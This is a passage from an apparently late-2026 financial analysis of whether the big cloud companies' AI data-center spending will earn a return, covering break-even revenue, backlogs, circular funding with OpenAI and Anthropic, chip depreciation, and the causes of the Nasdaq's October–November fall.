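By October 2026 the spending was bringing in a lot of revenue and some profit, but it was too early to tell whether it would repay its full cost. Cloud sales were growing by roughly enough to cover a year's spending, if the servers last six years. Much of the demand came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely partly on investors' money to pay their bills.

### What would count as a return

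An investment earns a return if it brings in enough cash over its life to cover the purchase price, the running costs and the cost of capital, which is what lenders and shareholders could have earned by investing elsewhere. A company that buys a server for $100 and gets back $100 over six years has lost money by this standard.

Some of the return is hard to see in the accounts. Meta uses AI to choose which ads to show, and the benefit appears only as higher advertising revenue. Google's AI answers may keep people from leaving for ChatGPT, in which case the return is revenue that Google would otherwise have lost. This makes it easier to calculate how much extra revenue the companies need than how much AI has produced.

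### The revenue needed

The four hyperscalers together forecast capital spending of up to $740 billion for 2026. If they all split it as Alphabet does, $481 billion (65%) would go to servers and networking equipment and $259 billion (35%) to data centers. The table assumes a 20-year life for the buildings, which is within Alphabet's range, and an 8% cost of capital.

| First-year cost | Servers last six years | Servers last four years |
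|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of servers | $80 billion | $120 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Cost of capital (8% of $740 billion) | $59 billion | $59 billion |
| Total | $152 billion | $192 billion |

The cost of capital falls in later years, as the companies recover part of the original sum. A level yearly payment, like that on a mortgage, would be about $130 billion if the servers last six years and $172 billion if they last four.

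These totals exclude electricity, staff and other running costs. If those take 30 cents of every dollar of sales, the companies need about $218 billion of extra revenue a year, or $275 billion if servers last only four years. The 30 cents is a guess, but it is plausible given that all of AWS's costs, including depreciation, come to about 61 cents per dollar of sales.

Applying Alphabet's mix of capital spending to all four companies has only a small effect on the estimate. Microsoft put about two thirds of its capital spending into computing equipment in its last fiscal year, according to *AI Dominates The Microsoft Conversation, But Not The Company's Business* (Morgan, 2026). In the latest quarter the share was about three quarters. If all four companies had that higher share, the first-year total would rise from $152 billion to $161 billion.

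A bigger simplification is counting all $740 billion as AI spending, because some of it goes to warehouses, robots or ordinary computing. Each tenth spent on those lowers the total by about $15 billion. The calculation also ignores taxes and resale value, and it assumes that every server is in use from the first day.

It also covers only one year's purchases. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, they will need another $206 billion a year before running costs, while most of the 2026 equipment is still on their books.

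### Is revenue growing fast enough?

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure together had about $39 billion more revenue from July to September 2026 than a year earlier, or $157 billion at a yearly rate. Their owners, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, plan to spend up to $595 billion in 2026. That spending would require about $175 billion of extra revenue if the servers last six years, or about $153 billion if a third of Amazon's spending is also for businesses other than AWS. These figures exclude Meta, which has no comparable cloud business.

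The growth is therefore close to what the companies need. But most of it came from equipment they bought in 2025 and early 2026, which has its own costs to cover. Cloud revenue has to grow by a similar amount again to pay for the rest of the 2026 equipment. That seems likely for 2027 if Jassy's forecast for AWS is right, because AWS alone would add about $74 billion.

Profits have also grown. Newsroom America reports that AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. The combined increase is about $56 billion at an annual rate. Amazon and Alphabet spent about $371 billion on property and equipment over the past twelve months, so the extra pre-tax profit equals about 15% of their spending.

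That figure overstates the return, because much of the equipment has hardly begun to depreciate. A full year's depreciation on $371 billion would be about $47 billion, and subtracting all of it would leave a return of about 2%. That is too low, because some of that depreciation is already in the accounts and unfinished data centers have yet to earn anything. The real return is probably in between, and the published figures cannot show whether it is above 8%.

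Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit. Morgan estimated it at $13.9 billion for April to June, or 43.6% of revenue. But his model has Azure growing 64% in that quarter, while Microsoft reported 43%, so his profit estimate may well be too high.

Google Cloud's figures now include sales of complete TPU systems to customers, who previously could only rent TPUs in Google's own data centers. Google also still rents them out. A sale brings in revenue sooner than a rental contract and may not recur. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, calling these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Kurian added that growth was very strong without them, but he gave no figure.

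### What customers have promised to buy

The three cloud companies had a combined backlog of about $1.8 trillion in October.

| | Backlog | Change in a year | Compared with current yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | +73% | 2.6 times that of Microsoft Cloud |
| AWS | $578 billion | More than doubled | 3.1 times |
| Google Cloud | Somewhat over $500 billion | | More than 4 times |

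The AWS figure comes from 鲍奕龙. The Google figure is converted from the 3.7 trillion, apparently in yuan, reported in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026). Microsoft's total covers all its business contracts, including office software, so it doesn't measure AI demand alone.

Backlog measures revenue before the cost of the equipment and electricity needed to deliver it. Rijo puts Alphabet's purchase commitments, future leases and similar obligations at $1.08 trillion, about twice Google Cloud's backlog. Some of the equipment Alphabet is buying will run search and YouTube, and the total includes some contracts at their maximum value, but the company is clearly relying on customers who have not signed yet.

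Microsoft's bookings (new contracts) fell 12%, as reported, but the comparison was with a quarter that included an unusually large Azure deal. The backlog was almost unchanged from July, so Microsoft signed about as much new business as it delivered.

Most of the 73% growth in Microsoft's backlog came from one contract. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That contract is in the latest backlog but not in the September 2025 figure of about $391 billion. Microsoft has since delivered at most $34 billion of it. Without the contract, the backlog would have grown by 9% to 18%.

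Anthropic has also committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If the backlog includes all of that, the two AI developers' contracts make up about two fifths of the total, and the rest has hardly grown in a year. This is a rough estimate, partly because the earlier total already included some older OpenAI contracts. Even so, Microsoft appears to depend on a few large customers itself, which Nadella has criticized rivals for doing.

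Microsoft's backlog growth will probably drop sharply in January, when both years in the comparison will include OpenAI's contract. If the backlog stays at $677 billion, its yearly growth will be only about 8%, even if the business hasn't changed.

### Who is paying for AI now?

Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter, about 11% of its total. That was more than it earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). The figure includes payments for computing and a share of OpenAI's own revenue. The breakdown remains unclear, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

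Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year to June. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI, according to an analysis described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). If the $24.1 billion was 70% of the total, all other customers together paid Microsoft only about $10 billion for AI.

Microsoft's capital spending that year was $145.3 billion. By the method above, it would need about $43 billion of extra revenue a year to cover that. OpenAI alone is now paying Microsoft at a rate of $40 billion a year, so Microsoft's return looks respectable, but it would look rather poor if OpenAI stopped paying.

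There are signs of wider demand, but few come with dollar amounts. Millward reported that the number of daily Copilot users had grown more than fivefold in a year, and Morgan put paid subscriptions at 30 million in July, up from 20 million three months earlier. 鲍奕龙 reported that the 500 largest American companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Amazon's Bedrock as a year before. Kurian said Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, including banks and other large companies as well as AI developers. High growth rates like these can start from a very small base.

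By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Adding this to the cloud companies' revenue would count some money twice. If a business pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI passes $40 of it to Microsoft, the two companies record $140 of revenue between them, but only $100 came from outside the two companies.

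OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone equal two fifths of the two developers' combined revenue in July. Both developers also have to pay staff and other computing suppliers. They can cover those bills only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying cash.

### Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay?

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, selling 980 million of them at $83 each, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is nearly twice its minimum commitment to Microsoft, which runs until May 2033. Anthropic also buys computing from other companies, so this does not show that it can pay for all its contracts.

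The shares fell below $83 within a week, and by 4 December they were about 45% above that price. Swings like these make new share sales an unreliable way to pay fixed bills. The listing is good evidence that Anthropic can pay its bills for the next year or two, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in the early 2030s.

OpenAI looks less secure. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) relayed a report that the company's growth was no longer speeding up. Revenue can still rise rapidly when its growth rate is stagnant, so this is a problem mainly because OpenAI's bills are rising so fast. The $10 billion it brought Microsoft from July to September was about 66% more than the average quarter in the previous fiscal year. If OpenAI's revenue grows more slowly than its bills, investors have to cover a growing gap.

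OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. That is about two months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, which is not unusual between large companies. If the balance grew much faster than revenue, it would be an early sign of trouble.

### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the money that AI developers spend on computing comes from the companies that sell it to them. Critics call this circular funding. The arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI works roughly like this:

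1. Microsoft invests cash in OpenAI and receives a stake in it. The cash counts as an investment, so it does not reduce operating income.
2. OpenAI promises to buy Azure services, and Microsoft adds the contract to its backlog.
3. Microsoft buys chips and builds or rents data centers to deliver the services.
4. OpenAI uses them, and Microsoft records revenue.
5. OpenAI pays with money from its own customers and from investors, including Microsoft.
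6. Microsoft's net income changes with gains and losses on its stake, which is why the company also reports profit without them.

Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a startup, which spends all of it on the company's computing services. If those services cost $3 billion to provide, the company reports $5 billion of revenue and $2 billion of operating profit. But the revenue was its own money coming back, so it ends up with $3 billion less cash and a stake in the startup. That may be an excellent deal if the startup succeeds. If the startup fails, the company has lost $3 billion despite reporting a profit on the services.

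For Microsoft and OpenAI, most of the money cannot be circular in this narrow sense. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by late 2025, spread over six years, but received about $34 billion of revenue from it in the fifteen months to September 2026. The difference must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

However, those other investors can include suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's Azure capacity running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia can therefore fund a developer that pays Microsoft, which buys chips from Nvidia.

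People use Claude and ChatGPT, so the demand is real despite the circular funding. But that funding makes the companies' results depend on each other. If OpenAI got into trouble, Microsoft could lose revenue, backlog and the value of its stake at the same time. Amazon, whose profit a year earlier included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, is similarly exposed.

### How long do AI chips last?

The break-even calculation depends more on how long the servers last than on any other assumption about the equipment. For the same $481 billion of servers, the first-year cost is $152 billion if they last six years, $168 billion if they last five, $192 billion if they last four and $232 billion if they last three.

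The companies disagree about how long servers last. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The same month, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which left the two only half a year apart. Alphabet still uses six years. Microsoft's change in July 2026 was to the assumed life of buildings, not chips.

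Critics think even five years is too long. Tim Arcuri, a semiconductor analyst at UBS, said the useful life of AI chips was shrinking to five years or less, according to Reuters' *The great AI buildout shows no sign of slowing* (2025). In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that it was two to three years and that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

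Old chips usually still work, and their owners say they earn enough to be worth running. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. He also said that when the contract for a batch of newer H100s ended, another customer took them at 95% of the original price. Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, said that TPUs seven and eight years old were in full use. Both men have an interest in saying that chips last, but their claims are specific, and it would be odd for Google to waste scarce electricity on useless chips.

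AWS cut the price of renting some Nvidia chips by up to 45% in June 2025, which supported the critics, but in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving some of them by about 15%. Prices normally fall as equipment ages, so the increase suggests that the shortage pushed prices up more than the arrival of better chips pushed them down.

Resale prices are a poor guide to what a hyperscaler's chips are worth, even though they would be a more direct test. Used chips are mostly sold in small numbers, and buyers also need the space and power to run them. If a hyperscaler sold hundreds of thousands of chips at once, the price would probably fall sharply.

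A company short of chips keeps its old ones running, but one short of power may do better to replace them, because new chips can earn more from the same electricity. Suppose a 100-megawatt site earns $400 million a year after running costs with old chips and could earn $1.2 billion with new ones. The new equipment costs $2.5 billion, or about $620 million in the first year for depreciation and the cost of capital. That is less than the $800 million of added income, so the company should replace the old chips even though they are still profitable.

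The 2026 evidence favors a useful life of five or six years over Burry's two or three, at least for chips bought around 2020 to 2022. It is a weaker guide to chips bought in 2026, because the companies are buying far more of them and a surplus later in the decade could lower rents when those chips are about halfway through that life.

### The argument for spending more

Jassy made the optimistic case on Amazon's October call. He called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but Amazon did not have that choice. Fitzgerald also quotes him as saying, "We can fund this plan." If AI becomes as important as Jassy expects, a company that waits for proof may permanently lose customers.

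His best evidence is that Amazon sells its capacity almost as soon as it installs it. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon adds an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers are "gobbling it up". *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Jassy had said customers had already booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027. Hood described a similar shortage at Microsoft.

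Sceptics reply that full data centers do not prove a good return, because a company can fill them by selling capacity below cost. AWS's rising profit margin makes that unlikely at present, but margins could fall as more of the spending shows up as depreciation. Bookings also depend on customers being able to pay, and some of them are spending investors' money.

Jassy expects Bedrock to become as large as EC2, AWS's service for renting out ordinary computing. He predicts that within two to three years, six to eight AI models will be able to handle at least 95% of work, and that most customers will use several (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). This would suit Amazon, which sells access to many models, but would be worse for OpenAI and Anthropic, because competition between similar models tends to push prices down. Cloud providers would then gain customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two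 of their largest, would be less able to pay them.

Meta told analysts that its Muse models are very expensive to run in the near term, but that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It says this will make Muse profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". An efficiency gain of that size is quite believable, given how fast the industry's costs have fallen.

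The condition about revenue is harder to meet. Suppose Muse costs $10 billion a year to run. After a tenfold improvement, the same use would cost $1 billion, but if people used it ten times as much, the cost would return to $10 billion. Meta would gain only if the extra use brought in money. Its competitors are improving too, so customers may get much of the benefit through lower prices.

### The argument against

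Sceptics point out that spending has grown much faster than sales. Reuters found this trend in October 2025, and it has continued. The table shows each company's revenue for the quarter divided by its capital spending.

| Revenue per dollar of capital spending | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5.0 | $2.6 |
| Alphabet | $4.3 | $2.5 |
| Meta | $2.6 | $1.9 |
| Microsoft | $2.2 | $2.0 |

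This ratio always falls when a company builds quickly, because it pays for a data center before the first customer arrives. But that cannot explain a falling ratio forever. Sumali Sanyal, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Xponance, told Reuters that markets would "start asking hard questions" without progress toward earning money from AI within three years, or by late 2028. The faster cloud growth of the past year counts as progress, although Sanyal did not say how much would be enough.

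Falling prices are a second worry. OpenAI has halved what developers pay to use its GPT-6.1 Terra model, according to a dasTECHNO headline. If prices keep falling, a server may bring in much less in its fourth year than in its first, even if it is always busy. Straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year, would then charge too little in the early years.

But lower prices for AI answers do not necessarily reduce income per chip. Better software lets the same chip produce more answers, and lower prices attract more use. A chip that produces three times as many tokens at half the price earns 50% more. Microsoft also found that prices for high-quality models were higher than it had expected in the latest quarter. Older chips are most at risk of earning less if the efficiency gains come mainly from new hardware, because their owners then get the lower price without the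 extra output.

The third objection is that the businesses that pay for the data centers are weakening. Google's search growth slowed, Windows revenue fell, and Chittum noted that Amazon's advertising revenue grew 12%, less than analysts expected. AI may be contributing to the slowdown at Google. If AI answers replace profitable searches, some of Google's new AI revenue only makes up for lost advertising sales.

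It is too early to call this a general decline. Meta's advertising grew 26%, Prime Day distorted Amazon's retail sales, and exchange rates and a strong year-earlier quarter explain most of the slowdown at Google. Google might have lost those searches to ChatGPT if it had built no AI products. In that case, its AI spending may be worthwhile even if it earns less than the old search business did, but shareholders would still be worse off than before AI arrived.

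## How much of the market's fall before and after the election did the earnings explain?

The October earnings probably explain between a sixth and a third of the Nasdaq Composite's fall from its record on 6 October to its close on 5 November. About half of the fall came before Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported, and about a third came after their reports, when the election results alarmed investors.

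The Composite covers more than 3,000 companies on the Nasdaq exchange and gives more weight to larger ones. The Nasdaq 100 covers only the largest. The S&P 500 covers large American companies in every industry, so it shows whether a fall spread beyond technology.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), published during trading on 5 November, gave several causes for that day's fall. The Democrats' victory could stall construction of data centers, higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller firms to raise money, investors doubted the return on AI spending, and many of the shares had already risen a lot. All of these causes are plausible, but they should affect different companies on different days, so they can be tested against which shares fell and when.

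### From the October record to early December

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Change since the row above | Recent news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 27,600 | | Record close |
| 23 October | about 25,960 | −6% | SpaceX and Meta had reported |
| 30 October | 25,437 | −2% | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Intel had reported |
| 4 November | about 25,740 | +1% | First trading day after the election |
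| 5 November | 24,315 | −5.5% | Sell-off over data center construction |
| 25 November | 23,586 | −3% | Nvidia had reported |
| 3 December | 24,773 | +5% | Partial recovery |
| 4 December | 24,187 | −2.4% | Reports of weak revenue at OpenAI |

The approximate levels are calculated from reported percentage changes. For example, The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) put the 5 November close nearly 12% below the record, which implies a record of about 27,600.

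The Composite lost about 3,300 points between its record and 5 November. Half of the loss came by 23 October, a sixth in the following week, and a third between 30 October and 5 November. Even on 29 October, the day of Alphabet's record fall, it closed at 26,185, slightly higher than on 23 October.

Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside* called the Nasdaq Composite's fall on 30 October its steepest one-day fall since March 2025, while Quiroz-Gutierrez called it the worst since June 2026. The Composite fell 2.9% that day, but it had fallen 4.18% on 5 June, according to The News International's *Nasdaq posts biggest drop since 2025 as investors dump AI stocks* (2026), so Kiplinger's claim is wrong. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 slides 4.8% as traders dump tech stocks* (2026) also reported a steep fall on 5 June.

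June's 4.18% fall was also larger in points than the fall on 30 October. The Nasdaq Composite was above 25,000 in June, so it lost more than 1,000 points, compared with 748 on 30 October. It had a smaller fall of 2.2% on 23 June, based on the closing levels in FRED's *NASDAQ Composite (NASDAQCOM)* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The blog post *AI spending doubts return as Nasdaq suffers its worst day since June* (Mark, 2026) used the same description for 22 October. Both descriptions can be correct if the fall on 30 October was larger.

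The $2.5 trillion loss often attributed to "the Nasdaq" occurred in one day, 5 November. A Reuters report written at the close and carried by The Straits Times attributed the loss to the Nasdaq 100, which fell 6.4%. Sunny K S's *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100* did the same. But *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN story carried by KSL, attributed it to the Nasdaq Composite.

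The Composite includes every company in the Nasdaq 100 and many smaller ones, so its companies probably lost somewhat more than $2.5 trillion. The $2.5 trillion is only part of the decline since October, because it excludes the more than $1 trillion that Nasdaq 100 companies lost on 30 October.

### What fell on 30 October

The hyperscalers' shares fell much less than those of the companies that make chips. Associated Press and Kiplinger reported these changes:

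| Group | Change on 30 October |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | Intel −28.6%, AMD −10.9%, Nvidia −4.2% |
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft −1.6%, Meta −1.5%, Alphabet −1.4%, Amazon −1.4% |
| Cryptocurrency companies | Coinbase −10.6%, Strategy −7.8% |
| Oil companies | ExxonMobil +2.2%, Chevron +1.8% |
| Consumer staples | Mondelez +3.9%, Colgate-Palmolive +2.3%, Coca-Cola +1.4% |

All four hyperscalers did better than the Composite, which fell 2.9%. Amazon was the most surprising, because its shares had been down about 7% the evening before and recovered most of that loss by the market close.

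This weakens the claim that investors were simply punishing high spending. The hyperscalers' spending is revenue for the chip makers, and the hyperscalers had just said it would keep growing in 2027. An investor who thought they were spending too much would have good reason to sell Amazon, but would have reason to sell Nvidia only if the spending seemed likely to stop.

Intel's forecast better explains the chip makers' losses that day. The company expected fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion and earnings of 25 cents a share, while analysts had forecast $17.3 billion and 45 cents. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, blamed continuing pressure on the personal computer industry. Intel's shares had their worst day since 1974, even though third-quarter profit had beaten expectations.

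The Tom's Hardware headline *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* probably went too far in blaming Intel for the losses across the chip industry. Nvidia makes most of its money from data centers, so a weak market for personal computers should hardly affect it. Yet Nvidia pulled the S&P 500 down more than Intel did, because it is a far larger company. Intel's forecast may have prompted investors to sell other chip shares they already thought were overpriced.

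AI spending may also have contributed to Intel's problem, and reduced sales at other chip companies, by raising the price of memory. Data centers use a lot of memory, and when demand is strong, makers of computers and phones have to pay more for it. The phone chip maker Qualcomm said on 4 November that expensive memory was hurting its sales, and KSL compared this with Intel's forecast.

Some journalists and analysts did blame the earnings more generally. CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points* linked the fall to the results of Alphabet, Amazon and Intel. It quoted Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge, who called the results "one of the worst tech earnings seasons in memory". His judgment seems harsh, because Microsoft and Meta had beaten revenue expectations and cloud growth had sped up.

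Adam Turnquist, a strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, told Kiplinger that large technology shares had been under pressure for two weeks because of worries about AI spending and rising financing costs. He thought the earnings had added to these worries by revealing slower growth in some core businesses. His explanation fits the dates better, since most of the October decline came before the three largest spenders reported.

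Turnquist also said that Apple had done better than other large technology companies in October because it needs less equipment and still has strong free cash flow. That is some evidence that investors cared about the cost of AI. But Apple fell 1.2% on 30 October, almost as much as the hyperscalers, so these advantages made little difference that day.

### Interest rates, oil and other outside causes

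Higher interest rates reduce the value of profits far in the future. Suppose a company will earn $100 in ten years. If investors require a return of 8% a year, they should pay about $46 for that profit today. If they require 8.5%, they should pay about $44, or 4.5% less. The same change takes less than 1% off the value of $100 due in two years. AI companies are especially exposed to higher rates because investors expect much of their profit to come later.

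However, interest rates do not explain the worst days. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from above 5.30% earlier in October to 4.93% on 30 October and 4.84% on 5 November, which should have helped shares. The yield then rose to 5.08% by 3 December, while the Nasdaq recovered slightly from its 5 November close.

The test is imperfect because a sell-off can lower yields, as investors who sell shares often buy government bonds. But the fall in yields still shows that a new rise in rates did not cause the losses on those two days. If yields were still rising after 6 October, that rise could explain some of the Nasdaq's earlier decline.

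Rates probably did more damage to the neoclouds, which borrow heavily. By 5 November, CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value since the Nasdaq's record. They fell about 19% over the two days after the election, so they must have lost nearly 40% before it. Neither the vote nor a modest shortfall in Google's search revenue explains that earlier loss well.

Lenders were worried too. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record 1,267.9 basis points on 5 November, according to The Straits Times, or about $1.27 million a year for every $10 million insured. At that price, a company will struggle to borrow more for chips, and its suppliers may then lose sales even if the hyperscalers keep buying.

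Oil is a weaker explanation. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose 2.4% to $113.43 a barrel on 30 October because of the war with Iran. Expensive oil adds to inflation and makes it harder for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to lower interest rates. But that should hurt most companies, and nearly as many S&P 500 shares rose as fell that day. By 4 December, Brent had dropped 19% to $91.63, but the Nasdaq was 5% lower than on 30 October.

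The oil and consumer companies are an imperfect comparison because ExxonMobil, Chevron, Mondelez and Colgate-Palmolive had all just reported good results, which would have helped their shares on any day. Oil companies also benefit from high oil prices. The number of rising shares across the S&P 500 is better evidence that the problem was mainly in technology.

The hack of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, cost more than $6 billion. It is a good explanation for the losses at Coinbase and Strategy, whose businesses depend on cryptocurrency. It may have made some investors more cautious about technology in general, but there is no obvious reason a theft of bitcoin would reduce sales of AI chips.

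High share prices had made the market vulnerable to bad news of any kind. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 10% from a peak in March, then reached new records in June. It fell almost as far again in July before reaching further records in September and October. The News International attributed the 4.18% fall on 5 June, which was larger than the fall on 30 October and came between earnings seasons, to strong employment figures and a sell-off in AI shares.

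High share prices help explain why mixed results could have such a large effect, because the same news would probably have caused a smaller fall if the shares had been cheaper. But high prices alone cannot explain why a fall begins on a particular day.

### How much is left for the earnings?

The Nasdaq lost about 520 points in the week from 23 to 30 October, when Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Intel all reported. A rough first estimate is therefore that the earnings explain a sixth of the total fall from its record to the 5 November close. This estimate may be too low, because unrelated good news earlier in the week could have offset some of the losses.

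A more generous estimate includes the whole 748-point loss on 30 October and the direct effect of Alphabet's fall the day before. Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value, roughly 1% of the Nasdaq's total, which would have taken nearly 300 points off the index. Together these losses make up just under a third of the market's fall.

Both estimates include Intel, whose forecast was part of the earnings season but was mainly about personal computers. An estimate for only the five companies in the $828 billion total would therefore be lower, though it is hard to say by how much because Intel's results affected other chip shares.

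The estimate could be higher if Meta's report on 21 October caused the fall on 22 October. Since 30 October was the worst day since June, the loss on 22 October must have been smaller than 2.9%. Counting a loss of nearly that size would raise the earnings' share to slightly more than half. But Meta beat revenue expectations and its shares rose that evening, so its report is a poor explanation for such a large fall.

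Worries about AI spending may still explain more than a third of the decline. Investors had known since July roughly how much the hyperscalers would spend, and they could have become more worried about it at any time. The October reports added a clearer picture of the spending's cost in cash, along with the disappointing results in search and retail.

The earnings may also have had a delayed effect. Investors already worried about Alphabet's cash may have been quicker to sell when the election brought more bad news. Attributing each day's fall only to that day's news would miss this effect.

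### What the election added

Democrats won both houses of Congress and many governorships on 3 November. Voters also sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

The local votes are the most direct threat to individual projects. Towns and counties usually control zoning and building permits, so they can delay or block a data center. A developer can try another town, but it may have to start again on permits and a grid connection. Sites that already have approval are harder to stop.

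State governments can affect many projects at once. Texas matters most, because Google, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI are making large investments there. KSL reported that the Texas governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on temporarily halting data center construction and ending some tax incentives. A governor generally needs the legislature's support for such changes, so her election does not guarantee them.

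Congress is probably a smaller threat in the short term. President Trump could veto a federal restriction, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Reuters that the governorships were an especially important part of the result.

Analysts expected construction to slow rather than stop. UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology, expected companies to drop at least 10% of their 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers. Up to 20% could face a much longer approval process (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

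Ives still expected spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. His main change was to move his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. This is consistent with the hyperscalers' October guidance, which covered years no later than 2027.

How much a drop in profit should lower a company's value depends on how long the drop lasts. Suppose a chip maker earns $100 every year and investors require an 8% return. If its profit falls by 30% two years from now and recovers the year after, its value today should fall by about 2%. If the profit never recovers, its value should fall by about 28%.

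The main index of chip shares fell about 12% on 5 November, far more than a one-year delay would justify. Investors may have expected lasting restrictions, or they may have been selling for other reasons as well. Companies can also build data centers abroad, and those would still need chips. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said on 4 November that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States.

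### Why did the market fall a day late?

The biggest problem with blaming the election for the market's fall is that shares rose on 4 November, when investors already knew most of the results. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, gained 1,569 points. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, noted that oil had fallen more than 8% and that investors seemed to hope for steadier policy under a divided government. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) added that investors were also relieved to know who would control Congress.

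But the companies most exposed to data center construction were already falling. The power producer Vistra lost 14% that day, Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%, and Nvidia lost 3%. These declines, masked by the rise in the overall index, fit the election explanation quite well.

Shares in Amazon, Meta and Google rose on the same day. KSL reported that investors expected restrictions on building to leave these companies with more cash. The main news that day was that the companies might have to build less, so the rise is better evidence of unease about AI spending than the share moves on earnings nights, when results and spending news arrived together.

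The effect lasted one day. On 5 November, Amazon and Alphabet each fell 2.2% and Microsoft fell 3.6%, still less than the Nasdaq's 5.5%. Investors may have decided that a shortage of data centers would cost the hyperscalers more in lost cloud sales than it would save them. For example, Jassy's forecast of more than 40% growth at AWS depends on building a lot of new capacity.

Other events could have contributed to the reversal. Asian markets fell sharply overnight, with South Korea's main index down 5.28%. Qualcomm had missed analysts' estimates the evening before, and its shares fell 9.5%. Oil prices rose again. But Qualcomm's results are too small to explain a loss of more than $2 trillion, and the Asian markets were reacting at least partly to the fall in American data center shares.

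The election therefore looks like the main trigger on 5 November. The hyperscalers' earnings don't easily explain that day's pattern, because investors had known them for a week. Higher interest rates had already weakened the neoclouds, so a possible construction delay was more dangerous for them than for Amazon or Google.

The selling spread further than it had on 30 October. Gioino reported during the afternoon that four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors were up, including consumer staples. By the close, all 11 were down. Some of the selling may have come from investors who had lost money on technology and sold other shares out of fear.

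Keith Lerner, the chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, thought the week's moves were mostly a knee-jerk reaction. If he was right, much of the loss should have reversed once investors had time to think. The economist Ed Yardeni welcomed the moves because he thought the AI build-out had become too speculative and preferred a gradual decline to a crash.

### What happened after the election?

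Nvidia's results were an early test of whether demand for AI equipment had weakened. On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Its data center revenue rose 110% to $107.6 billion. Total revenue was 20% higher than in the previous quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

That quarter ended on 25 October, so it could not show any effect of the election. The company's forecast for the next quarter is more useful. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the forecast was above analysts' expectations, so customers were still buying. But the forecast cannot show whether fewer data centers will open in 2028, as feared, because companies can order most of the chips for those sites much later.

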